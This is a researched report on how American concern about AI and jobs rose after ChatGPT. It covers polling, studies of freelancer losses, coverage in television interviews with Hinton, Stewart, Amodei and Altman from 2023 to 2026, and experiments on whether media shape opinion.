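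The 12-point rise among graduates is well above the margin of error, even though the sample is small. Gallup interviewed 239 working graduates in 2023, and if it interviewed about as many in 2021, the margin of error on the change is roughly 7 points. Worry also rose among workers under 35, from 17% in 2021, according to HR Dive, to 28% in 2023.

Answers to Gallup's other questions suggest that general gloom about the economy, which had accompanied earlier automation scares, does not explain the rise in worry about technology in 2023. That year, 20% of workers worried about being laid off, compared with 18% in 2021 and 31% in 2009, and 24% worried about wage cuts, compared with 23% in 2021. Of the six worries that Gallup tracks, only the one about technology had risen by more than chance would explain. Graduates had started to fear a technology that could write, but their general expectation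 of losing their jobs had not risen.

Nervousness about AI also rose outside the United States. The polling company Ipsos asks adults in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. On average, 39% agreed in late 2021, 52% in mid-2023 and 50% in spring 2024. The list of countries changed a little each time, and there was no survey in late 2022, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came before ChatGPT. Nervousness was greatest in English-speaking countries such as Australia and Britain, and lowest in Japan. In the 2023 survey, 36% of workers thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years.

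### What happened between December 2022 and August 2023

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Google searches for it peaked in April (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024, *Who Is AI Replacing?*). OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on March 14.

Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter in which it asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the signers. Most of the letter was about losing control of AI, but it also included the question, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?"

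Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, said on May 1 that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he worried about fake images and text, about jobs and, in the long run, about machines more intelligent than people. On May 30, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

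Only one of these events was mainly about jobs. About 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike on May 2, and they were still on strike when Pew's August survey ended. Pay from streaming was a large part of the dispute, but the writers also wanted limits on studios using AI to write or rewrite scripts. Their concern about AI was unusually organised, and it was mostly about future effects.

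### Employment in mid-2023

National employment figures showed no sign of displacement by AI that summer. US unemployment was 3.5% in July 2023, slightly lower than when OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 81% of Americans aged 25 to 54 had jobs, the highest share since 2001. Large technology companies had laid off tens of thousands of people since late 2022, but they mostly blamed rising costs and overhiring during the pandemic.

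These figures are weak evidence that nobody had lost work, because eight months is a short time for employers to reorganise around a new tool. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out that employment contracts adjust slowly, and that AI able to do only some of a worker's tasks could not yet replace the worker. Freelancers are easier to drop, because a client who no longer needs articles can stop ordering them.

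### The first measured losses, among online freelancers

The first economists to measure losses from generative AI therefore studied online platforms, where clients hire freelancers for short jobs. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the work histories of 92,547 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest platforms, from January 2022 to April 2023. They used difference-in-differences to compare writers, proofreaders and copy-editors with freelancers in less exposed occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release.

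After ChatGPT's release, writers on Upwork got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to the other freelancers in the study. Upwork was a small source of income for most people in the study, who averaged $171 a month there, so a typical loss would be about $9 a month.

The 2% probably understates how much harder it became to find work. In their 2024 version, Hui and colleagues estimate that a writer's chance of starting at least one new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of the usual chance. The two results look inconsistent because most freelancers get no new jobs in most months, and to include those months, the economists converted the number of jobs to a scale on which a change only roughly corresponds to a percentage.

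They found almost the same losses among designers and illustrators after two image generators, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, came out in April and July 2022. These freelancers took 2.1% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less. Something unrelated to AI is unlikely to have reduced work in two different trades just after the relevant tool appeared for each. Experience and good reviews did not protect freelancers in either group, and the most successful may have lost more.

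Demirci and colleagues measured demand directly by counting the jobs clients advertised on another large platform, which they do not name. They sorted about 1.2 million advertisements from July 2021 to July 2023 by the skills clients asked for, then compared writing, software and engineering with data entry, audio and video work. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, advertisements in the first group fell by 21% relative to the second.

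Their summary figures are enough to reproduce the result for writing. They worked with logarithms, which turn percentage changes into differences. The average logarithm of weekly advertisements per country fell from 2.23 to 1.74 for writing, a drop of 0.49. In the three comparison groups it fell by 0.24, 0.07 and 0.07, which averages about 0.13. The extra drop for writing is therefore 0.36:

e^(−0.36) ≈ 0.70

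Clients advertised about 30% fewer writing jobs than they would have if writing jobs had followed the same trend as the comparison groups. The same method gives shortfalls of about 21% for software and 10% for engineering.

The calculation also shows that demand was falling across the platform, even for work that ChatGPT was not supposed to affect. Data entry is an odd choice for a comparison group, since software can do much of it. With only audio and video as the comparison group, the estimated fall in writing jobs grows to about 34%. Rising interest rates were squeezing technology companies in the same months, which may also have affected the estimate for software.

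Advertisements can fall by 21% while jobs per freelancer fall by 2%. Upwork's data covered only people with active profiles in April 2023, so it excluded anyone who had given up and closed an account. Clients on the second platform hired someone for only about a quarter of the jobs they advertised, so advertisements and completed work need not fall together.

The findings conflict more seriously on programmers. *AI and Jobs*, published in December 2023, found that translators on a freelance platform lost work and earnings after ChatGPT's release, but web developers gained both. One possible explanation is that clients stopped advertising small programming jobs and kept the larger ones. Consistent with this, Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining jobs in the exposed groups were more complex and better paid.

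This evidence does not represent the labour market as a whole. Demirci and colleagues cite an estimate that 8.5 million people worldwide had found work through such platforms by 2020, 2.3 million of them full-time. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cautions that these platforms are a small part of the labour market and mostly leave out work done in teams or inside firms.

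### Whether the public could have known

Almost nobody who answered Pew's August 2023 survey can have been reacting to the research on ChatGPT and freelance work. The first version of the Upwork paper by Hui and colleagues is dated July 31, 2023, the day the survey began. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), which appeared in August, also found that ChatGPT had displaced demand in exposed kinds of work. Hui and Reshef's business school publicised their results that month in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023). Demirci and colleagues were using data that ran to the end of July, so they had nothing to publish before the survey.

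People could still have known about job losses from losing work themselves or from the news. In June 2023, The Washington Post ran a story about writers who had lost their work to ChatGPT. But far too few people had lost work this way to produce the jump on their own. Fourteen percent of American adults is about 36 million people, more than four times the number worldwide who had ever found work on freelance platforms by 2020.

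Harm is dated here from when it begins in the data, so whether concern came first depends on which concern and which workers are in question. The concern of the 37% of Americans who were mainly concerned in 2021, and of the 15% of workers who feared becoming obsolete, came before any measured loss from generative AI. When concern jumped in 2023, illustrators on Upwork had already been losing work for about a year and writers for several months. Some economists later dated a decline in jobs for young workers in exposed occupations to late 2022 as well, though others dispute that AI caused it. The 2023 jump still came before any effect was visible in national employment, and before almost any published measurement of a smaller effect.

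### Explanations for the jump

Too few people had tried ChatGPT for their experience with it to be the main cause of the rise in concern. In a Pew survey from July 2023, 18% of adults had used it. For use alone to raise concern by 14 points, nearly four in five of those users would have had to become mainly concerned. If use were the main cause, concern should also rise most among users and keep rising as more people try ChatGPT. But only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had used it by February 2024, and concern in that group had risen by 16 points.

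Workers' use of AI may explain more of their fear for their own jobs. Graduates were more likely than other workers to have tried ChatGPT, and their fear of becoming obsolete rose most. In most of its surveys since 2023, Gallup has found that workers who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely as others to be acutely worried about displacement. Gallup suggests that frequent users see AI take over parts of their work and start to wonder whether they are still needed. But people use AI most in jobs where it can do the most, so these workers might have been more worried than others even if they had never used it.

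Still, few Americans expected the technology to have a significant effect on their own jobs, according to TechNewsWorld's report on Pew's July survey of 5,057 adults.

News coverage could have reached people who never used ChatGPT. If coverage was the main cause, concern should have risen among both old and young people, and among those who had heard only a little about AI. It rose in all of these groups. Between the two surveys, the share who were mainly concerned rose from 31% to 47% among adults who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little.

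Hearing more about AI does not by itself explain the rise in concern. The share of adults who had heard a lot rose from 26% to 33%, but in December those people had been less concerned than people who had heard a little. If 7% of adults had moved from the less informed group to the better informed one and each group's views had stayed the same, concern would have fallen by about half a point. People in both groups must have changed their minds, or the people who joined each group must have been unusually worried. The content of what people heard probably mattered more than the amount, and in the spring of 2023 they were hearing that some of AI's inventors feared it.

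This makes coverage the best fit of the three explanations, but the evidence is circumstantial. Pew did not ask this question between December and August, so its polls cannot separate the effect of the pause letter in March from that of the extinction statement in May. People also hear about AI from friends and colleagues. Showing that coverage changes minds requires experiments, not just matching dates.

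The remaining possible explanation for the rise in concern is harms other than job loss, some of which were well documented before 2023. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to security footage. Journalists soon reported similar arrests of other Black men. Deepfakes had been circulating since 2017, and most were pornographic videos that used women's faces without their consent.

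These harms do not seem to have driven opinion. If they had, concern should have grown as the cases accumulated, and people who followed AI closely should have changed their minds first, but Pew's figure moved by one point between November 2021 and December 2022. Even in 2021, after the first wrongful arrests had made national news, 46% of Americans thought widespread police use of face recognition would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad. The New York Times reported another arrest, of a pregnant Detroit woman named Porcha Woodruff, on August 6, 2023, the last day of Pew's survey, too late to have had much effect on the results.

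The explanation works better for harms that generative AI made easier to cause or more visible. In March 2023 a fake photograph of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket fooled many people, and in May a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved share prices. Most people saw these fakes through news and social media, so their influence is hard to separate from that of media coverage.

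Existing harms help explain why concern was so widespread, though they cannot explain when it rose. In August 2023, 53% of Americans thought AI was doing more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private, and only 10% thought the opposite. Some of the 52% who were mainly concerned about AI that month were therefore worried about something they believed was already happening, and that may have had nothing to do with jobs.

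Over the following year ChatGPT gained users, but the share of Americans who were mainly concerned went from 52% to 51%. It fell slightly in every age group, including adults under 30, whose concern did not start rising again until after 2024. This suggests that trying the product was not what had alarmed people, since concern should otherwise have kept rising.

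## What television interviews and news coverage said about AI and jobs, 2023 to 2026

News coverage may have helped to raise concern about AI in 2023. In prominent interviews about AI over the next three years, when guests discussed jobs, they mostly made forecasts, and several gave the subject only a sentence or two. By the summer of 2025, some news programmes were also describing job losses to AI as already happening.

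### Geoffrey Hinton on 60 Minutes, October 2023

On October 8, 2023, five months after leaving Google, Hinton appeared on 60 Minutes, a Sunday news programme on the American network CBS. The interviewer, Scott Pelley, first asked whether humanity knew what it was doing. He later asked whether AI systems were conscious and why people couldn't just turn off a malevolent one, according to the transcript in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023).

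Unemployment came up once, when Pelley asked what the risks were. Hinton first named "a whole class of people who are unemployed and not valued much" because machines do what they used to do. Pelley did not ask him to elaborate. Pelley then listed some of Hinton's other worries, including fake news and battlefield robots, and asked how to ensure safety. In response, Hinton raised the possibility of machines taking over.

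Hinton gave no date, number or occupation, so no employment figures could have confirmed or refuted his forecast. The interview came two months after the Pew survey that recorded the jump in concern, so it cannot have caused that jump. CBS showed an updated version of the interview the following year.

### Jon Stewart on The Daily Show, April 2024

The comedian Jon Stewart spent far more time on work. On April 1, 2024, he devoted a long segment of The Daily Show, a satirical programme on the cable channel Comedy Central, to the promises of AI companies. The programme is soft news, meaning entertainment, such as talk shows and comedy, that carries some news to people who do not seek it out.

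TheWrap's *Jon Stewart Explains the AI 'Bait and Switch'* describes how Stewart contrasted clips of AI's promoters talking about curing diseases with one of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg showing off an app that helped make toast. One promoter called AI more profound than fire or electricity. Stewart said earlier technologies had also been promoted as an end to drudgery, "and the reality is they come for our jobs." He then showed people in the industry describing a smaller workforce as one of AI's attractions. He also had little faith in the replacement jobs, calling a "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI, just a "text question guy" whom AI could easily replace. Another series of clips showed six presidents, from George H. W. Bush to Joe Biden, promising that displaced workers could retrain.

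Stewart was partly right about the history, as what happened to telephone operators shows. The clips were good evidence of what some companies hoped to do. But neither the history nor the clips could show that AI had displaced anyone by April 2024, so his conclusion about AI was a forecast. The studies of freelance writers and illustrators would have been stronger support.

The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart finally got to share his AI story* praised the montage of executives for showing how absurd their shared jargon was. But a montage also takes remarks out of context and gives the speakers no chance to reply.

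Stewart's guest that night was Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator. According to Morris (2024), Stewart told her that Apple, which had carried his previous programme, had asked him not to interview her. iMore's *Watch the viral AI clip* reports that he also told her Apple would not have let him make the AI segment. If Stewart's account is right, a technology company's objections kept this criticism from viewers of his earlier programme.

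### Dario Amodei's warning, May to November 2025

The most widely repeated forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unlike Hinton's forecast, this one included numbers and a deadline. US unemployment was then a little over 4%, so even a rise to 10% would more than double it.

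Axios published the interview on May 28, 2025. Alongside the forecast, it listed recent job cuts as signs that the change had begun: 6,000 at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. Of the three, Axios quoted only CrowdStrike as citing AI. Readers could easily have taken all 8,000 cuts as early proof of Amodei's forecast, though companies also cut jobs for other reasons.

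Pew's August 2024 survey suggests that most Americans already expected AI to reduce jobs before Amodei's warning, since 64% of adults expected it to mean fewer jobs in the country over 20 years. Amodei said he was speaking out because he did not think the danger was "on people's radar", and Axios described most Americans as unaware of the threat to their jobs. Amodei may have been right that few people expected the losses to come so soon or to fall on office workers in their twenties.

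CNN broadcast Amodei's interview with Anderson Cooper the next evening. Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview* reports that he compared AI to "a smart college student" at entry-level tasks such as summarising documents and writing code. He said that 60% of people were using AI to help with their work and 40% to automate it, and that the share automating it was growing. He also told Cooper that he had no exact timeline, a caveat that is easy to overlook beside the estimate of "one to five years". Maruf also cites sceptics who thought AI would automate certain tasks rather than whole jobs, or that progress would slow as companies ran out of good training data.

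CNN overstated Amodei's forecast in its headline for *AI entrepreneur warns of potential future job losses* (2025), a short clip from the interview. According to the headline, he warned that AI could wipe out "all" entry-level white-collar jobs, but he had forecast half.

Cooper interviewed Amodei again for 60 Minutes on November 16. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* repeats the forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could be lost, now within the next five years. Taken literally, this moved the end of the forecast period from May to November 2030. Amodei's quoted words are more cautious. He found it hard to imagine that there would not be "some significant job impact" without intervention, and worried that it would be broader and faster than with earlier technologies.

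Some people in Silicon Valley accused Amodei of exaggerating AI's risks to promote his company. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) argued that he was calling for the kind of regulation that Anthropic could afford. A warning that AI will soon do the work of millions of graduates also promotes AI. But Amodei had suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models, which he pointed out was against his own economic interest. He told CBS that he would not always be right but was "calling it as best we can". His possible motives are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they cannot show whether the forecast is wrong.

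Journalists were still following the forecast a year later. In May 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Amodei was changing his account of what AI would do to work. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) called the essay a rebuttal in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. McCrory's argument is compatible with the original forecast, because he was describing the present and the forecast still had almost four years to run.

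### Stewart's podcast appearances, 2024 to 2026

Stewart made his most extreme forecast in June 2024 on The Town, a podcast about the entertainment business. Berger (2024), in *Jon Stewart rings the alarm on AI*, quotes him predicting that AI would "decimate labor" and do its damage very fast once it arrived. He thought products that companies had not yet released could probably replace 70% of the labour force. He was guessing about systems he had not seen, and nothing in the employment data at the time pointed to a figure near that size.

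Stewart interviewed Hinton on his own podcast, The Weekly Show, in an episode released on October 9, 2025. The conversation was long and friendly, and much of it was about how a neural network learns to recognise a bird (The Singju Post, 2025). Stewart suggested that AI would disrupt work as industrialisation and globalisation had, but in a much shorter time. Hinton replied that this seemed "very probable", adding that some economists disagreed but most people expected AI to replace "mundane intellectual labor".

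Stewart next asked whether most people in the field shared Hinton's fears, but not which jobs, how soon, or why the economists disagreed. Near the end he went back over the dangers they had discussed, naming misuse by people and AI turning on humanity but not unemployment, and added electricity use and a possible financial bubble.

Economists had a fuller chance to explain their views in April 2026, when Stewart spoke to Daron Acemoglu, who had measured the effect of industrial robots, and David Autor, who had explained why automation had not ended work. According to The Singju Post (2026), they discussed disruption to white-collar work and policies such as wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job. MIT News quoted Autor as saying that the United States should neither shut AI down nor "regulate it to death", but that AI would not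 favour workers unless someone steered it. Unlike a prediction of inevitable losses, this conditional forecast gave listeners something to ask of politicians.

### Sam Altman on The Tonight Show, December 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first appeared on a traditional late-night talk show on December 8, 2025, according to LateNighter's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman to Sit With Fallon, Marking Late-Night TV Debut*. Jimmy Fallon, who hosts The Tonight Show on NBC, opened by asking him, "What is ChatGPT?" Altman said it was a chatbot that could teach people anything and help them work much faster. When they talked about his baby son, Altman said he could not imagine caring for a newborn without ChatGPT.

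Later Fallon asked, "What are we worried about?" Altman said he worried most about the speed of change. ChatGPT was only three years old, he said, and the world had never adopted a technology so fast. *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried* (Fore, 2025) quotes him as saying that jobs might change over "pretty fast", but that he had no doubt people would find new ones and hoped they would be much better.

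Both halves of Altman's answer were forecasts. Earlier waves of automation brought new jobs, but often not for the people who had lost theirs. Fallon did not ask what would happen to a 45-year-old copywriter in the meantime, which would have tested Altman's optimism.

LateNighter's *Sam Altman's Tonight Show Spot Offers Introduction, Not Interrogation* pointed out that Fallon also didn't challenge a more doubtful claim, Altman's account of people who had been cured after putting their symptoms into ChatGPT. One reader commented that the interview felt like an advertisement. TechRadar's *Sam Altman tells Jimmy Fallon that AI is the 'equalizing force'* called his case eloquent on the surface, but said the show was hardly the place to explore larger issues, such as privacy and the ownership of the work AI learns from.

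The friendly format has some value. Fallon's programme exists to entertain, and LateNighter accepted that his role was to welcome a guest rather than interrogate him. Fallon's open question about worries got Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to acknowledge upheaval in jobs in front of people who might never read a newspaper article about it. An easy interview can also expose a weak argument. In *Sam Altman Is NO Steve Jobs* (2025), a technology industry podcast from Newcomer, the hosts called the setting "softball" and thought Altman had still failed to explain what his product was for.

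The contrast critics often draw between Fallon and Stewart partly reflects a difference in format. Stewart's 2024 segment was a monologue about people who were not in the room, which makes it much easier to be tough. When he had Hinton as a guest, he too began by asking what AI was, and he accepted a one-line forecast about jobs without asking for evidence. He was sceptical of executives' promises but much less so of warnings. Both men's viewers heard confident claims about the future of work that nobody on the programme tested.

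### From forecasts to reports of harm, 2025 and 2026

News programmes had by then started to report effects on jobs as already happening. On August 31, 2025, CBS (2025) introduced a report by David Pogue by saying that AI had "already become a disruptor in the labor market". It cited as evidence a 6.7% fall in job postings over the previous year, with entry-level jobs hit especially hard, though it added that the push for AI had not affected every industry. The 6.7% figure covered all job postings, and CBS did not compare occupations exposed to AI with others, so the figure did not by itself show an effect of AI.

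PBS News Hour's *How AI may be robbing college graduates of traditional jobs* (2025) was more careful. Unemployment among recent graduates had reached 5.8% in early 2025, and PBS called AI one of several challenges they faced. CBS News' *College grad unemployment surges as employers replace new hires with AI* cited unnamed economists and stated outright that AI was replacing entry-level jobs. Researchers were still arguing over how much of young workers' difficulty was due to AI, but of the two reports, only PBS's treated the harm as uncertain.

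By 2026 late-night programmes were doing the same. In March, the Daily Show correspondent Ronny Chieng interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, about his fear that AI could cause human extinction. TheTVDB's summary of the episode, *Sterling K. Brown*, lists "stealing jobs" among the things AI was already doing, while treating humanity's downfall as a "maybe". In this account, the audience could take job loss as given before the interview turned to a larger threat.

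The journalist Josh Tyrangiel took a middle position. In April he discussed his Atlantic article on AI and jobs in PBS News Hour's *How worried should Americans be as AI threatens jobs?* (2026). The programme reported that some prominent people expected catastrophe, that others saw hype, and that the data so far were "deeply contested". On May 11 he was Stewart's guest on The Daily Show, shortly before the release of a book about useful applications of AI, as LateNighter's *Jon Stewart, Jordan Klepper Share Daily Show Anchor Duties This Week* (2026) had announced. According to Episode Calendar's *The Daily Show* (2026), he argued that the public should push, while there was still time, for AI that works with people instead of replacing them.

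### How many people watched

Far more people watched 60 Minutes than The Daily Show. Fortune (2023) gives the average audience for 60 Minutes in the season before Hinton's interview. Adweek reports the audience for the following week's episode, which was dominated by the war between Israel and Hamas. TheWrap's *'60 Minutes' Season 58 Premiere Scores Over 10 Million Viewers* covers the season opener, seven weeks before Amodei appeared. LateNighter (2024) gives the figures for Stewart's AI episode.

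| Broadcast | Viewers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 Minutes, 2022–23 season | almost 9 million | weekly average |
| 60 Minutes, October 15, 2023 | 7.3 million | viewing on the same day |
| 60 Minutes, September 2025 | 10.03 million | season opener |
| The Daily Show, April 1, 2024 | 693,000 | viewing on the same day |
| The Daily Show, April 1, 2024 | 1.67 million | viewing within three days |

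60 Minutes had about ten times Stewart's same-day audience. But Stewart's audience more than doubled within three days, and the AI clip reached a million views online in under half a day, according to iMore. Stories from 60 Minutes drew another 15 million online views a week in 2023. Adding online views to television viewers can count the same person more than once, because someone may watch a clip several times or watch it after seeing the broadcast.

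Even an audience of 7.3 million is only about 3% of American adults, while the rise in concern between December 2022 and August 2023 was the equivalent of 14% of adults. If broadcasts like these changed national opinion, they must have done so mostly because other outlets repeated what was said, as they did with Amodei's forecast. Fore was still quoting that forecast in December 2025, in an article about Altman.

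### Alarmism or company messages?

Critics accuse the media both of frightening people about AI and of repeating what AI companies want people to hear. Researchers can determine which is more common through content analysis, which involves coding a large sample of stories for topic, tone and sources. A few famous interviews aren't enough to settle the question, because people remember the dramatic ones.

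Xian, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, analysed 24,827 news articles from January 2018 to November 2023. They used software to sort the articles into topics and a language model to classify their tone, and found coverage mainly neutral to positive. Articles about business were the most favourable, while those about regulation and security tended to be neutral to negative. The main topics they highlight are business, companies' technical developments, regulation and security, and education, and do not include employment.

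This is evidence that coverage in ChatGPT's first year was not mostly alarmist, and it is consistent with the optimism Fast and Horvitz found in The New York Times up to 2016. Coverage could still have increased worry, since a few frightening stories may stay with readers longer than many pleasant ones about new products. Software that scores tone can also misread an article. For example, it would probably count a cheerful report that a company has automated its call centre as positive, even if the people who worked there were unhappy about it.

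The evidence that companies shape the coverage is older. *An Industry-Led Debate?* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles about AI from British news outlets over eight months of 2018. Almost 60% were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, and about a third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities. Neither study covers the period after May 2025, when Amodei's forecast and reports about graduates made jobs a central topic, so the balance may have changed since.

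Amodei's interviews also show that both complaints can apply to the same report. When the head of an AI company says AI may eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, a journalist who reports it faithfully produces an alarming story that also passes on a company's message. Altman's reassurance came from a company too. Hinton had left Google and had no product to promote, yet his forecast was closer to Amodei's than to Altman's, so commercial interest alone cannot explain the warnings.

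The same few people also kept reappearing. Hinton spoke to both Pelley and Stewart, Amodei gave both his major television interviews to Cooper, and Tyrangiel was on PBS and then The Daily Show within five weeks. Axios quoted Aneesh Raman, a LinkedIn executive, in its article about Amodei, and PBS had him as the guest in its report on graduates. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which sells AI products. None of the guests in the main interviews appeared as someone who had lost a job to AI. The economists who measure such losses spoke at length with Stewart on a podcast, almost a year after Amodei's warning.

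## Whether interviews and news coverage change opinion about AI

Millions of people heard Hinton, Amodei and Altman talk about the future of work, but audience figures do not show whether anyone changed their mind. In experiments, a short clip or text can shift people's answers by a small to moderate amount immediately afterwards. Most of these experiments measured opinion only once, so they cannot show whether the shift lasts. A single programme reaches too few people to noticeably change the result of a national poll. Months of coverage across many outlets could, though that is much harder to prove.

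### How coverage could change opinion

Agenda-setting is the power of news coverage to determine which issues people think about. Someone who sees three reports in a month about graduates losing out to AI may start to rank job losses above privacy among AI's dangers, even if she already expected AI to eliminate jobs. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of public discussion of AI in health, cites earlier research in which media exposure influenced how important people thought regulatory issues were. Such a change would appear in answers to questions about salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with others, but it might not change their forecasts about employment.

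Much persuasion works through framing, the choice of what to stress. A journalist can present the same call-centre software as a relief from tedious work or as a threat to staff. When both framings circulate, some communication researchers expect the more frequent one to have more influence on opinion, an idea they call the loudness hypothesis. Most studies of AI coverage have found it more favourable than unfavourable, so if the hypothesis is right, the news should have made people keener on AI.

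People also take cues from figures they trust. Few viewers can judge a claim about neural networks, but anyone can understand that Hinton, who helped invent them, is frightened. If such cues matter most, his reputation may have affected viewers more than his one sentence about unemployment.

Soft news could extend all these effects to people who avoid politics. Baum (2002), in *Sex, Lies, and War*, compared Americans' media habits with how closely they followed several foreign-policy crises, and argued that many people who pay little attention to politics learn about such crises incidentally, while looking for entertainment. Feldman (2017), in *Assumptions About Science in Satirical News and Late-Night Comedy*, adds that jokes make a hard subject easier to follow and give people something to talk about at work.

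These viewers may hear a gloomier account than the rest of the news gives. Baum's *Circling the Wagons* found that soft news relied less on knowledgeable sources than traditional outlets did and was more likely to emphasise possible bad outcomes. But Baum studied coverage of foreign policy, and Fallon's cheerful interview with Altman shows that talk shows can also make AI sound friendlier.

### Experiments with late-night comedy

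The best research on late-night comedy concerns science and climate change. Feldman, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2011), in *The Impact of The Daily Show and The Colbert Report*, used a 2008 national survey and found that viewers of the two satirical programmes paid more attention to science, the environment and global warming. The link was strongest among people with the least formal education, as Baum's argument would predict. But a survey taken at one time cannot show that the comedy created the interest, since people who already like science may also like comedy about it.

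*Climate as Comedy* (Brewer and McKnight, 2015) avoided this problem by randomly assigning what people watched. In spring 2013, 424 people, nearly all aged 18 to 24, saw a video about a minute long. One group watched Jon Stewart describe how a climate sceptic with funding from oil billionaires had concluded that global warming was real. Another watched Stephen Colbert, who played a conservative talk-show host, pretend to be shocked by the same research. A control group watched a clip from *Finding Bigfoot*. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 9, how sure they were that global warming was happening.

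The average was 6.32 in the control group, 6.91 among those who saw Stewart and 6.83 among those who saw Colbert. Researchers often report such differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. In Stewart's case the spread was about 1.93:

d = (6.91 − 6.32) / 1.93 ≈ 0.3

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.3 means that the average person who saw Stewart was surer than about 62% of the control group. The effect of Colbert's clip was 0.26, and neither clip had a significantly larger effect on liberals than on conservatives.

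About 10% of those who saw Stewart thought he did not believe in global warming, and another 23% could not tell. Colbert's irony confused more people, with 16% thinking he did not believe in it and 32% unsure. Brewer and McKnight also found that people who often watched either programme at home were no surer about global warming than otherwise similar people. They suggest this is because the programmes had rarely covered the subject in the preceding months and because people report their own viewing inaccurately. Still, an effect found in an experiment may be hard to detect among ordinary viewers.

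In late 2014 the same researchers tested a longer segment from Last Week Tonight, a satirical HBO programme hosted by John Oliver. In *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate* (Brewer and McKnight, 2017), 288 people watched Oliver talk about either internet regulation or climate change. In the climate segment, about four and a half minutes long, he filled a studio with 97 scientists to outnumber three sceptics. People who saw it scored 0.33 points higher than those who saw the other segment on a seven-point measure of their own belief in global warming (d = 0.24), and 0.58 points higher on a similar measure of whether they thought most scientists believe in it (d = 0.44).

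The effect on viewers' own beliefs was statistically significant only when Brewer and McKnight left out 15 people who had watched the climate segment and then misreported Oliver's views. They applied no such test to the control group, so they removed inattentive or hostile viewers from only one side of the comparison.

The result for beliefs about what scientists think is stronger, and it came mostly from people with little interest in the environment. Among those with the least interest, the estimated score was 4.48 without the climate segment and 5.87 with it. Among those with the most interest, it was 6.32 without the segment and 6.43 with it. This pattern is consistent with soft news mainly informing people who have not already heard the news elsewhere.

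Viewers of Stewart's 2024 segment on AI had to take more on trust than viewers of these clips. A comedian can inform people that nearly all climate scientists agree about something already happening, but Stewart was making a forecast about AI and jobs, on which economists have reached no such agreement. Opinions about AI may still be easier to change, because fewer people had settled views on it in 2024 than on climate change in 2013. Brewer and McKnight thought that satire might have larger effects on subjects about which fewer people have settled views.

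The experiments also differed from ordinary viewing. The participants were mostly young and well educated, and they had agreed to watch a video. At home they could have changed the channel or looked at their phones.

### News use and attitudes to AI

For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They asked people how often they followed technology news and whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it or banning it. Compared with people who seldom followed such news, those who followed it almost every day became more favourable to AI by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The comparison controlled for people's earlier attitudes, education, party and other traits.

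The people who followed the news most closely were becoming less hostile to AI, the opposite of what critics of alarmist coverage would expect. The researchers also examined 114 stories from large American newspapers and television channels over the same months and found that 55% presented AI as a source of progress and 33% as a danger that might get out of control.

The public was more pessimistic about AI than news coverage was. Asked what first came to mind about AI, 13% of respondents named a danger of that kind and 9% named progress. Only 38 people, or 2% of the sample, mentioned job loss. Another 11% thought of science fiction, often the Terminator films. Watching science fiction was not by itself associated with a change in support for AI. But among fans of the genre, those who regularly talked about technology with others ended up much less supportive than those who never did. Brewer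 and colleagues suggest that frightening films may come up in conversation more often than reassuring ones.

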